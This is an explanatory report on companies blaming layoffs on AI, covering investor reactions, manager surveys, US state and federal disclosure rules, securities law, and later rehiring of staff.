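Blaming AI can make a layoff look like progress when the real reason is weak sales or past overhiring. But companies also name AI because they need the savings to pay for it, or because their managers sincerely but mistakenly expect it to do the work soon. There is better evidence for these two explanations than for deliberate deception, which few managers have any reason to admit. Investors, the supposed audience for the deception, have rarely rewarded it.

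### A better story for investors

Suppose two companies each cut 1,000 jobs. One says orders have fallen, and the other says AI lets fewer people do the same work. An investor who believes both statements will expect lower sales at the first company and higher profits at the second, even if the companies are in equally bad shape. Managers who care about the share price therefore have a reason to mention AI.

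The forecasting firm Oxford Economics suspected that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs because doing so "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to weak demand or "excessive hiring in the past". Its report, quoted in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026), came out on 7 January 2026, six days before Forrester's press release. The firm's evidence was that productivity growth wasn't accelerating, and that employers had attributed just 4.5% of job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025. Both facts suggest that AI wasn't replacing many people, but neither shows why a particular company mentioned it.

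In the same data, employers attributed 245,000 job cuts in those months to market and economic conditions, more than four times as many as to AI. This is a problem for the argument, because if AI were such a good excuse, we would expect more employers to have used it. Perhaps it is only believable in some industries. A software company with falling sales could easily blame layoffs on AI, while a furniture chain with empty shops would struggle to. That would fit Andy Challenger's remark that AI-related cuts had been limited outside the technology sector until mid-2026, though the pattern could also reflect that AI is more useful for writing software than for selling furniture.

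Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, described an older version of the tactic to Fortune. Companies used to announce "phantom layoffs" that they never carried out, because share prices rose on the news. The trick stopped working a few decades ago, when investors noticed that the layoffs weren't happening.

### Do investors reward AI layoffs?

Mark Ma of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues studied hundreds of AI investment and layoff announcements that US public companies had made over five years. Ma (2026) reports in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* that the average share-price reaction to the layoffs was close to zero. The reaction was negative or close to zero in more than half of the cases. Block, whose shares rose about 17%, was an exception.

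A few exceptions like Block can hide small losses at other companies. If one company in 20 gained 17% and the other 19 lost an average of 0.9%, the overall average would be about zero.

However, naming AI could have helped a company even if its share price didn't react. Suppose a company's shares would have fallen by 5% if it had admitted to weak demand, but didn't move because it cited AI instead. Citing AI would have prevented a 5% fall, yet the company would count as a zero in Ma's average. To measure this benefit, researchers would have to compare companies in similar financial condition that gave different reasons for their layoffs.

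Goldman Sachs made a partial comparison of this kind in late 2025. *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025) reports that shares fell by an average of 2% after companies attributed layoffs to benign causes such as automation, and fell further when companies cited restructuring. The 2% is relative to the wider market, according to HR Grapevine's *Companies who cut jobs for 'efficiency' underperforming market rivals, Goldman finds* (2025). Mentioning technology may therefore have slightly limited the fall in share price, unless the companies that cited restructuring were already doing worse.

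Goldman's analysts also compared companies announcing layoffs with others in the same industries. Debt, interest costs and capital spending had grown faster at the companies cutting jobs, and profits had grown more slowly. The analysts concluded that investors probably didn't believe the official reasons. Investors can see a company's debts in its accounts, so citing AI is unlikely to distract them for long.

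Some reports go further and suggest that investors now punish companies for AI layoffs. Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026) bases this on a CNBC count of 23 companies that had linked layoffs to AI. By 15 May, 13 of them were trading below their announcement-day price. But if each stock were equally likely to rise or fall, 13 or more would be down about a third of the time, and a share price months later also reflects everything else that has happened since the announcement. This count is much weaker evidence than Ma's study or Goldman's.

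Managers may keep citing AI because they sincerely expect investors to reward it, though investors rarely do. Ma writes that managers expect both AI investment and job cuts to raise a company's value. Some may be relying on experience, since Clifford notes that share prices used to rise when companies announced layoffs as part of a strategic restructuring. The jump in Block's share price was also more memorable than dozens of small falls.

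Managers also have to justify AI spending to their boards. Gartner (2026) reported in October that 44% of chief executives struggled to show stakeholders financial returns from AI. A chief executive who has spent heavily on AI can point to a smaller payroll as a return, whether or not AI made it possible.

However, naming AI has become riskier with the public. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) cited an August CBS News and YouGov poll in which 61% of US adults expected AI to reduce economic opportunities for most people, while 21% expected it to increase them. If chief executives became more cautious in response, that could help explain why job cuts attributed to AI fell sharply between July and October. The November rebound suggests that any such caution was neither universal nor permanent.

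### Layoffs that pay for AI

Suppose a company cuts 1,000 jobs that each cost $150,000 a year. This frees $150 million a year for computing power and AI engineers, even though the company hasn't automated any tasks. If it says it is cutting the jobs "because of AI", that is true in a sense, but many people will assume that software has replaced 1,000 workers.

Many large companies plan to pay for AI partly through cuts. In August 2026 Gartner surveyed 150 finance executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $250 million. *Enterprises risk undermining AI returns* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 54% planned to fund higher AI spending in 2027 by cutting staff and costs in selling, general and administrative departments, such as sales, finance and human resources. *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that only 4%, or about six respondents, were drawing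 on savings from AI they already had.

In Woollacott's breakdown, 25% of the companies named savings on staff or consultants as a source of money for AI, 23% named other departments' budgets, 15% named cuts to software subscriptions, and 46% planned to use new money. These shares and the 4% add up to 113%, so some respondents must have named several sources. But 54% and 46% add up to 100%, so the 54% may be everyone who didn't choose new money. In that case, at most a quarter of the companies, rather than more than half, would be cutting staff or consultants to pay for AI, and some of those would be cutting only consultants.

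The 4% figure is consistent with a separate Gartner finding from October. According to TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026), 3% of organisations were getting AI cost savings from productivity, yet 85% planned to spend more. Most companies therefore have to find the extra money elsewhere.

How many jobs a company would need to cut to pay for AI depends on its AI budget. The median large company in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, which is the cost of two jobs at $150,000 each. A company with that budget doesn't need a mass layoff. But companies that build data centres might, and Fortune reported in May that Microsoft and Meta had said they needed to cut staff to free up cash.

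AI spending can also grow faster than companies plan. CFi.CN's *2027超半企业裁员投AI Gartner警示过早减员风险* (2026), a Chinese report on the Gartner finance survey, says that 47% of companies overspent their AI budgets in 2026, mainly because usage fees were higher than expected. Budgets were set to rise by an average of 15 to 16% in 2027.

Gartner analyst Nauman Abbasi criticised companies for demanding that AI investments pay for themselves within 12 months. If an AI system takes 18 to 24 months to set up, as Gownder says, it cannot meet that deadline. A layoff can, because the company in the example would recover its money in six months if it spent $75 million on severance. A finance chief who has promised quick returns from AI may therefore cut the jobs first and leave the software for later.

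Ma found that some companies laid people off to free up capital before they invested in AI. He also found that AI-related layoff announcements became more frequent as AI investment announcements did. Ma thinks this reflects a deliberate strategy of pairing AI investment with job cuts. The pattern alone can't show that, because it would also appear if AI were replacing workers or if talking about AI had become more fashionable.

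Gartner's earlier survey of 350 executives gives a better reason to doubt that working AI caused most of the cuts. Companies with high returns from autonomous technology had cut staff at nearly the same rate as those with modest or negative returns (Gartner, 2026). If companies were cutting jobs because AI had taken over the work, the ones where it worked well should have cut more. One would expect similar rates if most companies were cutting to save money or in the hope of later gains. But Gartner ran the survey in the third quarter of 2025, before the current generation of AI agents.

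### Correcting earlier overhiring

A chief executive who lays people off after hiring too many has to admit a mistake to give the true reason. Attributing the layoff to AI makes it look like good management. Amazon and Block both grew very fast during the pandemic, so overhiring is plausibly part of the reason for their cuts.

Overhiring can also make AI look more productive than it is. Suppose a team of 100 people does work that 80 could do. AI then saves a tenth of the work, so 72 people are enough, and the company cuts 28 jobs. Output stays the same, and output per worker rises by 39%. An executive could honestly report these figures and credit AI with the whole gain. But AI made only 8 of those jobs unnecessary, and the company could have cut the other 20 without it.

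Overhiring becomes a less convincing explanation as time passes. The pandemic hiring boom was over by 2023, and many technology companies had large layoffs in 2022 and 2023. If a company blamed AI for job cuts in late 2026 that were really due to overhiring, it would have kept its surplus staff for several years. That can happen, since managers may put off an unpleasant decision until they have an occasion for it, and AI could be that occasion. None of the surveys of executives included a question about overhiring, so the evidence for it comes from individual companies' headcounts.

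An employer can also be frank about overhiring and still credit AI, as Jack Dorsey did at Block.

### Managers who believe it

Cappelli urged people to read layoff announcements closely, because companies often say only that they expect AI to cover the work. "They're just hoping," he told Fortune, adding that they say it because they think investors want to hear it. A manager can both hope AI will cover the work and say so to please investors. The survey by Davenport and Srinivasan showed that such hopes were common.

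Chief executives may be especially likely to overestimate AI because they see it do easy things. An open letter to business leaders, *What's Really Behind The So-Called "AI Layoffs"?*, quotes a head of product whose chief executive built one app with AI in a weekend and then wanted to fire 20% of the product staff to "make room for AI". The letter also cites the chief executive of Box, a software company, who thinks people in his position are too far from the detailed work. They use AI to generate a contract or a prototype and conclude that an agent could do the whole job, but somebody else has to check the clauses and find the bugs.

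The weekend app story is a single anonymous anecdote, but a chief executive impressed by such a demonstration could well give the kind of order Forrester's clients describe.

Dorsey's letter to Block's shareholders shows how a company can blur the AI it has with the AI it is still building. In the passage quoted by Arab Times (2026), he wrote that a much smaller team could do more by using "the tools we're building". Block's programmers were already using AI every day, so his claim had some basis, but it relied partly on unfinished tools.

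Ma and colleagues also analysed what managers said about AI in about 10,000 transcripts of earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. The tone was consistently optimistic and had no significant relationship with productivity. This shows that managers' public confidence is a poor guide to what AI is achieving. It doesn't show whether they believed what they said, because insincere managers would also sound optimistic when talking to investors.

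Some managers may have given the explanation little thought. In April 2026 Kristin Stoller, a Fortune editor, wrote in the newsletter *The AI Layoff Trap* about a dinner with senior human resources executives. One of them, from a Fortune 500 company, said of its layoffs that "we didn't have a lot of strategic intent". A company that cuts jobs because its competitors are doing so may repeat their explanation without believing it or intending to deceive anyone.

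Managers might also want to push the remaining staff to use AI. If a support desk shrinks from 200 people to 150 and the number of requests stays the same, each person has a third more to handle and a strong reason to try it. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase cut about 700 jobs in May 2026 while its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, outlined plans for smaller, "AI-native" teams, according to Axios. Such teams need people who are willing to use AI.

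Layoffs seem to be a bad way to achieve that. Ma and colleagues analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that comments about AI became sharply more negative after a company announced AI layoffs. Some of the new comments may have come from people who had just lost their jobs, so the change probably overstates how much the remaining staff turned against AI. But fear for their own jobs still gives the remaining staff a reason not to help automate the work.

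### What managers admit

HR Dive reported that 59% of hiring managers in a Resume.org survey said their companies framed layoffs or hiring slowdowns as AI-driven because this "plays better with stakeholders" than admitting to financial constraints. Resume.org, a website that helps people write CVs, surveyed 1,000 US hiring managers in December 2025, according to HRTechEdge's *Hiring Surges, Layoffs Linger*.

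In *The Great Turnover*, the press release for Resume.org's survey, a commentator named Dennison says AI has become an explanation because it "sounds strategic and forward-looking". Resume.org, a CV website, published the survey and presumably paid for it, and a striking statistic gets the company into the news.

The wording makes the 59% hard to interpret. Respondents had to agree or disagree with a practice and a motive at once, so a manager whose company emphasised AI because AI was the reason had no accurate answer. The figure also covers hiring slowdowns, not only layoffs. Hiring managers know whom their own team may recruit, but many have no part in writing layoff announcements.

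Other answers in the same survey suggest that AI was more than an excuse for some of the 59%. Conffab's *The Great Turnover* (2026) reports that 45% of respondents saw little or no effect of AI on staffing, another 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new hires, and 9% said it had fully replaced certain roles. If everyone answered both questions, at least 4% of companies must have emphasised AI although it had little or no effect on their staffing, because 59% and 45% add up to 104%. The survey is therefore good evidence that some companies do this, but it gives almost no idea of how many, since the share could be as high as 45%.

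Employers can also have a motive to keep quiet about AI. People Matters reports that in a survey of laid-off workers by Resume Genius, another CV website, 22% said their employer had confirmed AI's involvement, while a further 31% suspected it but hadn't heard it from their employer. These suspicions are weak evidence because the workers had no access to the company's plans, but they would fit Andy Challenger's observation that some companies avoid publicity about AI cuts.

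### Deceit or optimism?

In February 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that some companies were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do", according to Fortune, but that AI was also displacing some workers. He said he didn't know the exact percentage. Altman has commercial reasons both to play down AI's harm to workers and to play up its abilities, so it's hard to say which way his interests would bias him. Both claims fit the evidence from individual companies.

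Altman's two groups, however, leave out the optimists and the companies that cut jobs to pay for AI. Both would have kept the jobs if it weren't for AI, but AI isn't doing the work.

Forrester's observation that companies attribute layoffs to AI they do not have is equally consistent with deceit and with optimism about AI. Gownder called AI a "scapegoat", which implies that the companies knew the real reason was financial. To show that, he would need evidence of what their managers believed when they decided on the layoffs.

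The managers' next actions are better evidence of their motives than the announcement. If they expect an AI agent to take over by Christmas, they should be paying engineers to connect it to the company's systems and staff to test it, which managers who only want an excuse have no reason to do. Careful optimists would also keep some of the support workers until the agent had been shown to work. A company that dismisses everyone in March without a budget for installing the software will have trouble explaining how it expected the work to get done.

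## Must employers give the true reason for a layoff?

In the United States, employers generally do not have to give the true reason for a layoff, or any reason at all. Outside Montana, they can dismiss most private-sector workers without cause, unless the motive is illegal, such as discrimination. Three states have passed or adopted rules on disclosing AI's role in mass layoffs, and securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about important facts. Neither seems to have exposed an employer that falsely claimed to have replaced staff with AI.

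### What a federal notice contains

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people at one site, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). Unless the employer is closing the site or a whole unit, the layoff must also affect at least a third of the site's workforce or at least 500 people.

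The notice must include the expected date of the layoff and whether it is permanent, but it does not have to include the reason. An employer that gives less than 60 days' notice, for example because a major customer suddenly cancelled, has to explain only why the notice is short. An employer that breaks the rules can owe each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits.

Many layoffs don't require a federal notice. The hypothetical software company that cuts 50 of its 200 support workers would not have to send one if all 200 worked at the same site, because it would be cutting only a quarter of them.

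A false reason can still hurt an employer in court. If a company tells a 58-year-old that AI has taken over the job and then hires a 30-year-old to do it, a jury may treat the false explanation as evidence of age discrimination. But the worker would win because of the discrimination, not because the company exaggerated what its AI could do.

### New York's blank boxes

New York was the first state to ask employers about automation. Since March 2025, its WARN form has had a checkbox for layoffs related to "technological innovation or automation". An employer that ticks it must name the technology, such as AI or robots (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*).

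More than 160 companies filed notices in about the first year, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to National Law Review. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*, a summary of a WIRED article, gives the same number for the first 11 months. The filers reportedly included Amazon, and leaving the box blank was at least consistent with what its chief executive had told investors, that the company's October 2025 layoffs were not really AI-driven.

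It is less certain that the boxes are still blank. On 3 December, Giella (2026) repeated in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that no notice had cited AI, but the claim covered only "the year since New York made the change". That year ended in March 2026, just as employers across the country began blaming AI for far more job cuts.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain why none of the 160 companies ticked the box. Employers attributed about 5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025 to AI. If each company had a 5% chance of ticking the box, the chance that none would do so is less than one in 3,000. However, a few large employers accounted for many of the cuts blamed on AI, so the share of companies blaming it was probably lower. If that share were 1%, the chance of no ticks would be about one in five.

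Employers also have reasons to leave the checkbox blank when AI contributed to a layoff. Sarah Rodehorst, chief executive of the software company Onwards HR, warned of "real reputational risk" in remarks to Bloomberg quoted in her company's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). A layoff may also be hard to connect with a technology when a company takes years to reorganise around it. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Gutstein and Uddin, however, describe the checkbox as mandatory.

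A blank box doesn't prove that a company's public claims about AI were false. Managers who cut jobs because they expect an AI agent to be working by Christmas could reasonably say they haven't automated anything yet. A company that cuts jobs to pay for data centres could also leave the box blank.

Comparing a company's notice with its public statements about the same layoff would be more informative. If a company publicly said AI had replaced its New York staff but left the box on its notice blank, it would have to explain the difference.

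### What other states require

California will require much more detail under Senate Bill 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The law applies when an employer lays off at least 50 people within 30 days at a site with 75 or more workers, closes such a site or moves it at least 100 miles away. The hypothetical software company would therefore have to give notice under California law but not under federal law.

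If AI or other automated technology is the sole or a substantial cause of the cuts, the employer must state at the top of the notice that it is for "a technology displacement". The employer must also list the number, occupations and location of the jobs, the functions it will automate and the type of system, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). The law contains no start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027 under California's usual rule, although Giella gives July 2027.

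The law is unclear about anticipatory layoffs. Employers must list job functions that "will be automated", so they probably have to disclose these layoffs even if the software isn't finished. But they must also name the type of system that "substantially resulted in" the displacement, and a company without a working system could argue that none did. A company that cuts jobs only to pay for AI elsewhere doesn't have to mention AI, because no technology is replacing those workers.

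The law could deter AI washing without banning it. A company that publicly blames AI for an ordinary cost cut would have to either leave AI out of its notice to the state or describe a system it does not have. Journalists and former employees could compare the notice with the press release.

Legislators removed the bill's strongest provisions before passing it. Early versions, collected in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), would have required 90 days' notice and given displaced workers at larger employers first claim on other jobs there. Employers would also have had to report when they permanently stopped hiring for a job because of AI. The final law only requires the state's Employment Development Department to study AI's effects on hiring and report by January 2028. Without the employer reports, the law leaves out much of AI's likely effect on jobs, since British executives who expected AI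 to shrink their workforce said most of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people.

Connecticut has required a simpler disclosure since 1 October 2026. Employers that send the state a federal WARN notice must disclose whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI or another technological change, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. This seems to require a yes or no answer. National Law Review interprets it as covering cases in which technology was only a contributing factor, a lower threshold than California's "substantial part".

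### Bills that would require regular reports

Both houses of New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act in June 2026, which would make companies report on AI every year, whether or not they announce a mass layoff. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) would require companies to estimate how many people they had displaced, hired or decided not to replace because of AI, and to describe how they use AI and who oversees it. The state would have to publish totals by industry, region and company size, but not individual companies' answers, so outsiders could not use the reports to check a particular announcement.

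Governor Kathy Hochul had probably not signed the bill by early December. It was still unsigned when its sponsors campaigned for it on 27 August, and Giella did not list it among the state's rules on 3 December. The law firm Seyfarth (2026) notes that bills passed in June may not be decided until the end of December. Hochul might also sign in return for an amendment that delays the first reports, which are due on 1 March 2027, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*.

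Hochul could also veto the bill. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, notes in *New York Senate Passes Bill Mandating Annual AI Workforce Impact Report* that she has vetoed other substantial AI bills under pressure from business. Clark (2026) reports in *Full list* that in November 2026 she vetoed a requirement for generative AI systems to warn users about inaccurate answers.

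Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. House members from both parties introduced a version in June 2026. Neither bill had become law by early December, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

| Rule or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who reports | What they report, and to whom | Penalty |
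|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York WARN question | In use since March 2025 | Employers with 50 or more staff that must file a WARN notice | Whether automation was involved and which technology; to the state labour department | No separate fine known |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | In force since 1 October 2026 | Employers that must send a federal WARN notice | Whether AI or other technological change was involved; to the state labour department | No separate fine known |
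| California SB 951 | Signed, not yet in force | Employers making mass layoffs, closures or relocations at sites with 75 or more workers | Jobs, functions and type of technology; to workers, the state and local officials | Up to $500 a day under the existing notice law |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Passed by legislators, apparently unsigned | Businesses with more than 50 employees and all listed companies operating in the state | Yearly estimates of jobs lost, gained and left empty, and details of AI use; to the state labour department | Up to $500 a day, reduced or waived if the company complies within 90 days |
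| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Before Congress | Companies and federal agencies | AI-related layoffs and other effects on jobs; to the US Department of Labor | None mentioned in Giella's account |

### What companies may tell investors

A company that gives investors a false reason for a layoff may break securities law. Investors who sue under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule must show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them about a material fact and that they lost money as a result. Dismissed workers can't sue under this rule unless they bought or sold the company's shares.

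A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If the hypothetical software company has annual revenue of $3 billion, the $3 million it saves by cutting 50 support jobs is 0.1% of its revenue, so a false explanation for the cuts may not be material. A false claim that AI allowed a company to dismiss 40% of its staff would be much more likely to be material, because investors who believed it would expect far higher profits.

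Companies can usually avoid the problem by giving no reason. The Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that investors can't sue under this rule over silence alone. A company that does give a reason must include any facts needed to keep it from being misleading, such as the fact that a contractor now does the work.

Intent is harder to prove. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court required investors' complaints to make deceit or recklessness at least as plausible as an innocent explanation. Managers have an innocent explanation if they cut jobs because they sincerely expected AI to take over the work, and surveys suggest that many did. To counter that explanation, investors might need an internal message showing that managers knew the AI agent had failed its tests.

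A law Congress passed in 1995 gives predictions extra protection. Private investors generally can't sue a listed company over a forward-looking statement if it came with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if they can't prove that the company knew the statement was false. If the software company tells investors that its agent will handle a quarter of customer requests by Christmas and the agent is late, they would find it hard to sue. The company has no such protection if it falsely claims that the agent is already handling those requests. The law also doesn't protect companies from cases brought by the SEC.

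The SEC can sometimes win without proving intent to deceive. Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice AI system for taking drive-through orders and claimed that it eliminated human order-taking. In January 2025 the SEC found that people had to intervene in the vast majority of orders. It relied on a provision that covers negligent misstatements in the sale of securities. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor finances.

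In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

Both cases concerned products that supposedly did human work, while the SEC's 2024 cases against Delphia and Global Predictions concerned investment services. No decided case seems to have depended on an employer's claim to have replaced its own staff with AI, but the evidence in such a case could closely resemble the evidence against Presto. If a company told investors that an AI agent had replaced 50 support workers, investigators could check whether contractors were still answering the same requests.

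### Where workers can challenge the reason

In Australia, many workers can challenge the redundancy itself. Under the Fair Work Act 2009, a redundancy is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job because of changes in how it operates. The employer must also have carried out any consultation required by the relevant workplace agreement or industry award, and have had no reasonable way to redeploy the worker. If the redundancy isn't genuine, the worker can claim unfair dismissal, and the Fair Work Commission can order the employer to take the worker back or pay up to 26 weeks' wages. New employees and some high earners can't bring a claim.

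This gives workers a way to contest layoffs made before the AI is ready. Commonwealth Bank reversed 45 job cuts soon after the union took the dispute to the Commission. In the United States, the same workers would generally have had no similar claim.

Australian employers must also tell the government why, in writing, when they decide to dismiss 15 or more people for economic, technological or structural reasons. But a redundancy can be genuine even if the company misleads the public about AI. For example, a company that hands work to a contractor may no longer need its own employees to do it. The High Court made such arrangements easier to question in *Helensburgh Coal v Bartley* (2025), which allows the Commission to consider whether an employer could have given its contractors' work to the employees it dismissed.

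British law more readily allows employers to lay people off because they expect to need fewer workers. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a job can be redundant if the employer's need for that kind of work has fallen or is expected to fall. An employer that plans 20 or more redundancies at one workplace within 90 days must consult workers' representatives and give them its reasons in writing. The representatives can ask whether the AI software exists, but an employment tribunal generally won't decide whether relying on it was a wise business decision.

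### Would mandatory disclosure produce honest answers?

The sponsors of New York's bill want regular data on which industries and regions are losing jobs to AI, so that the state can direct training there (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). Unlike the count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, the bill's reports would not depend on what employers choose to make public, and they would include jobs that companies quietly leave unfilled.

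The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 951* (2026), which analyzed an earlier, broader version of the bill, estimated that the state would spend $1.8 million to set up the system and at least $400,000 a year to run it. Those sums are small for a state of California's size. An employer already writing a layoff notice should be able to add a few details about the technology fairly cheaply.

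The cost objection is stronger against New York's bill. The bill would require companies to report how often and for how long they use AI, and how they protect sensitive personal data when they do. A business with 60 employees might have to collect this information from every team, even if it had never laid anyone off because of AI.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a job lost to AI. New York's bill would require an estimate of employees displaced "in full or in part" because of AI. If an AI agent accounts for ten of 50 job cuts and falling sales account for the rest, one honest manager might report ten, while another might report 50 because AI was part of the reason for the whole cut. California's phrase "substantial part" is also unclear, since a fifth of the jobs may or may not count as substantial.

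Companies that fear bad publicity have a reason to report the lowest number they can defend, and fines may not be enough to stop them. Even if California treated a misleading notice as a violation for all 60 days, the maximum fine at $500 a day would be $30,000. Cutting 50 jobs that cost $60,000 each saves 100 times as much in a year. A listed company that fears an investor lawsuit might be more careful, but it could respond by saying less about AI both in public and on the form.

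Regulators could avoid much of the argument about causes by asking when the AI system went into regular use and how much of the work it was doing on the day of the notice. An employer could still lie, but former employees could contradict a date more easily than a judgement about the layoff's cause. California's new notice must name the type of AI, but the employer doesn't have to say whether it is already running.

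## What happens after a company cuts jobs before its AI works?

Many companies refill at least some of the jobs. In two surveys, about a third of the employers that had cut jobs in connection with AI said they had since rehired staff or reinstated positions. Others leave the jobs empty and accept slower service, or manage with fewer staff until the software is ready. Forrester predicted in late 2025 that employers would reverse half of all layoffs attributed to AI, but nobody has published the data needed to check this prediction.

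### What Forrester and Gartner predicted

Forrester's *Predictions 2026* forecasts that half of AI-attributed layoffs will be "quietly reversed, with jobs returning offshore or at lower wages". In its January press release, Forrester wrote "over half" but attributed the figure to the same predictions. ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* quotes the full report, in which Forrester expected much of the work to go to lower-paid people "under the guise of AI". The report's example was Amazon's checkout-free shopping technology, which Forrester said relied largely on remote workers in India.

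Gartner has made several similar-sounding forecasts. In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027 half of the organisations expecting to cut their customer service workforce significantly would abandon those plans. These organisations may never have dismissed anyone. In February 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that had attributed job cuts to AI would rehire staff for similar work under different job titles. The headline of the 2026 forecast limits it to customer service, but the forecast itself does not.

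In the autumn, Gartner switched from counting companies to counting people. In September, Gartner (2026) forecast that 30% of employees laid off because AI replaced them "will need to be rehired" by 2029, often at a significantly higher cost. When Gartner (2026) repeated the forecast in October, it changed "will need to be rehired" to "will be rehired" and added the condition "if organisations don't overhaul workforce planning" to the headline.

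| Forecast | What it counts | Share | Deadline | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, June 2025 | Organisations that planned large cuts in customer service and drop the plan | 50% | 2027 | Not mentioned |
| Forrester, late 2025 | AI-attributed layoffs that employers reverse | 50%, later "over half" | None stated, but part of the predictions for 2026 | Lower wages, or offshore |
| Gartner, February 2026 | Companies that blamed AI for cuts and rehire for similar work | 50% | 2027 | Not mentioned |
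| Gartner, September and October 2026 | Employees replaced by AI who are rehired | 30% | 2029 | Often higher |

Suppose ten companies each blame AI for cutting 100 jobs. If five of them later hire five people each for similar work, Gartner's February forecast is right, although only 25 of the 1,000 jobs have come back. Forrester's forecast would require 500 jobs to be refilled, assuming it counts jobs and not announcements, but a contractor's staff in India could fill them. Gartner's October forecast covers only the people AI replaced. If AI replaced 200 of the 1,000, the forecast would require 60 rehires. Gartner presumably means people whom companies tried to replace with AI, since a company has little reason to rehire people whose work AI can do.

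The two firms also disagree about cost, which largely determines whether a reversal hurts the company. The hypothetical software company that cut 50 support jobs at $60,000 each saved $3 million a year. If it refills half of them with contractors at $20,000 each, it still saves $2.5 million a year. If it pays $75,000 for each of those 25 jobs, it saves about $1.1 million, before severance and recruitment. A company can therefore reverse half of a layoff and still save money. TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* points out that when jobs return offshore or at lower pay, workers bear the loss rather than the employer.

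Forrester's forecast also combines two kinds of offshoring. One company might hire offshore contractors because its AI failed, while another might have planned to hire them all along and used AI as an excuse. Only the first has reversed its decision, but in both cases an outsider would see the work move to a country with lower wages.

Forrester and Gartner both sell advice on how to avoid these mistakes, and neither firm's public summary explains how it arrived at its percentage. Gartner's October release introduces its workforce planning framework and advertises its conference for heads of human resources. In the release, Gartner also reports that only 19% of organisations plan their workforce effectively, based on a July survey of 297 HR heads. The condition in the headline makes the forecast hard to disprove, because if fewer than 30% of these workers return, Gartner can say that companies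 took its advice.

### The 55% who "regret" AI layoffs

According to ITPro, Forrester's report also included the statistic that 55% of companies that had cut staff in favour of automation regretted it. By August 2026, TNW had written that Forrester "reports that 55% of employers regret laying workers off for AI". Recruiting News Network went further and credited the figure to Forrester's own "survey of leaders".

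The number very probably comes from Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025), a press release published in April, about half a year before Forrester's predictions. Orgvue sells workforce-planning software. It commissioned the research firm Vitreous World to survey 1,163 senior business leaders in February and March 2025, mostly at organisations with at least 2,000 people, or 500 in Australia and parts of Asia. Of these leaders, 39% said they had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI, and 55% of that group admitted making "wrong decisions about those redundancies".

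The 55% therefore refers only to leaders who had made such cuts, and amounts to about 250 of the 1,163 people surveyed, or 21%. Orgvue's headline refers to "55% of businesses", which makes it easy to mistake the figure for a share of everyone surveyed. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* and Hoque, Davenport and Scade's *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* both give the correct group.

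"Regret" is also stronger than what the leaders admitted. Someone who cut 100 jobs and thinks ten were the wrong ones to cut has made wrong decisions about redundancies, but might willingly cut the other 90 again.

ITPro cites Forrester's 55% and, a few paragraphs later, Orgvue's survey as further evidence for the same point. If Forrester took its number from Orgvue, ITPro has presented one finding as two. ITPro also describes the 39% as UK business leaders, though the survey covered eight countries and territories.

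The survey was small, and the leaders answered it almost a year before Gownder's remark and before most of the layoffs that employers have publicly blamed on AI. The 55% figure is therefore weak evidence of how companies that cut jobs in 2026 now feel about those cuts.

### How many have rehired

Later surveys have measured rehiring instead of regret. Orgvue's *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026) reports a September 2025 survey of 300 human resources managers in the United States. Of the organisations that had cut jobs because they expected AI to save money, 32% had needed to rehire staff. Among companies that had made layoffs, 23% said they had relied on general assumptions about what AI could do instead of analysing particular roles.

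The result in Canada was similar. HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* reports on a survey of 1,365 hiring managers by the recruitment company Robert Half. Among employers that had cut jobs while first adopting AI, 34% had reinstated the same or very similar positions.

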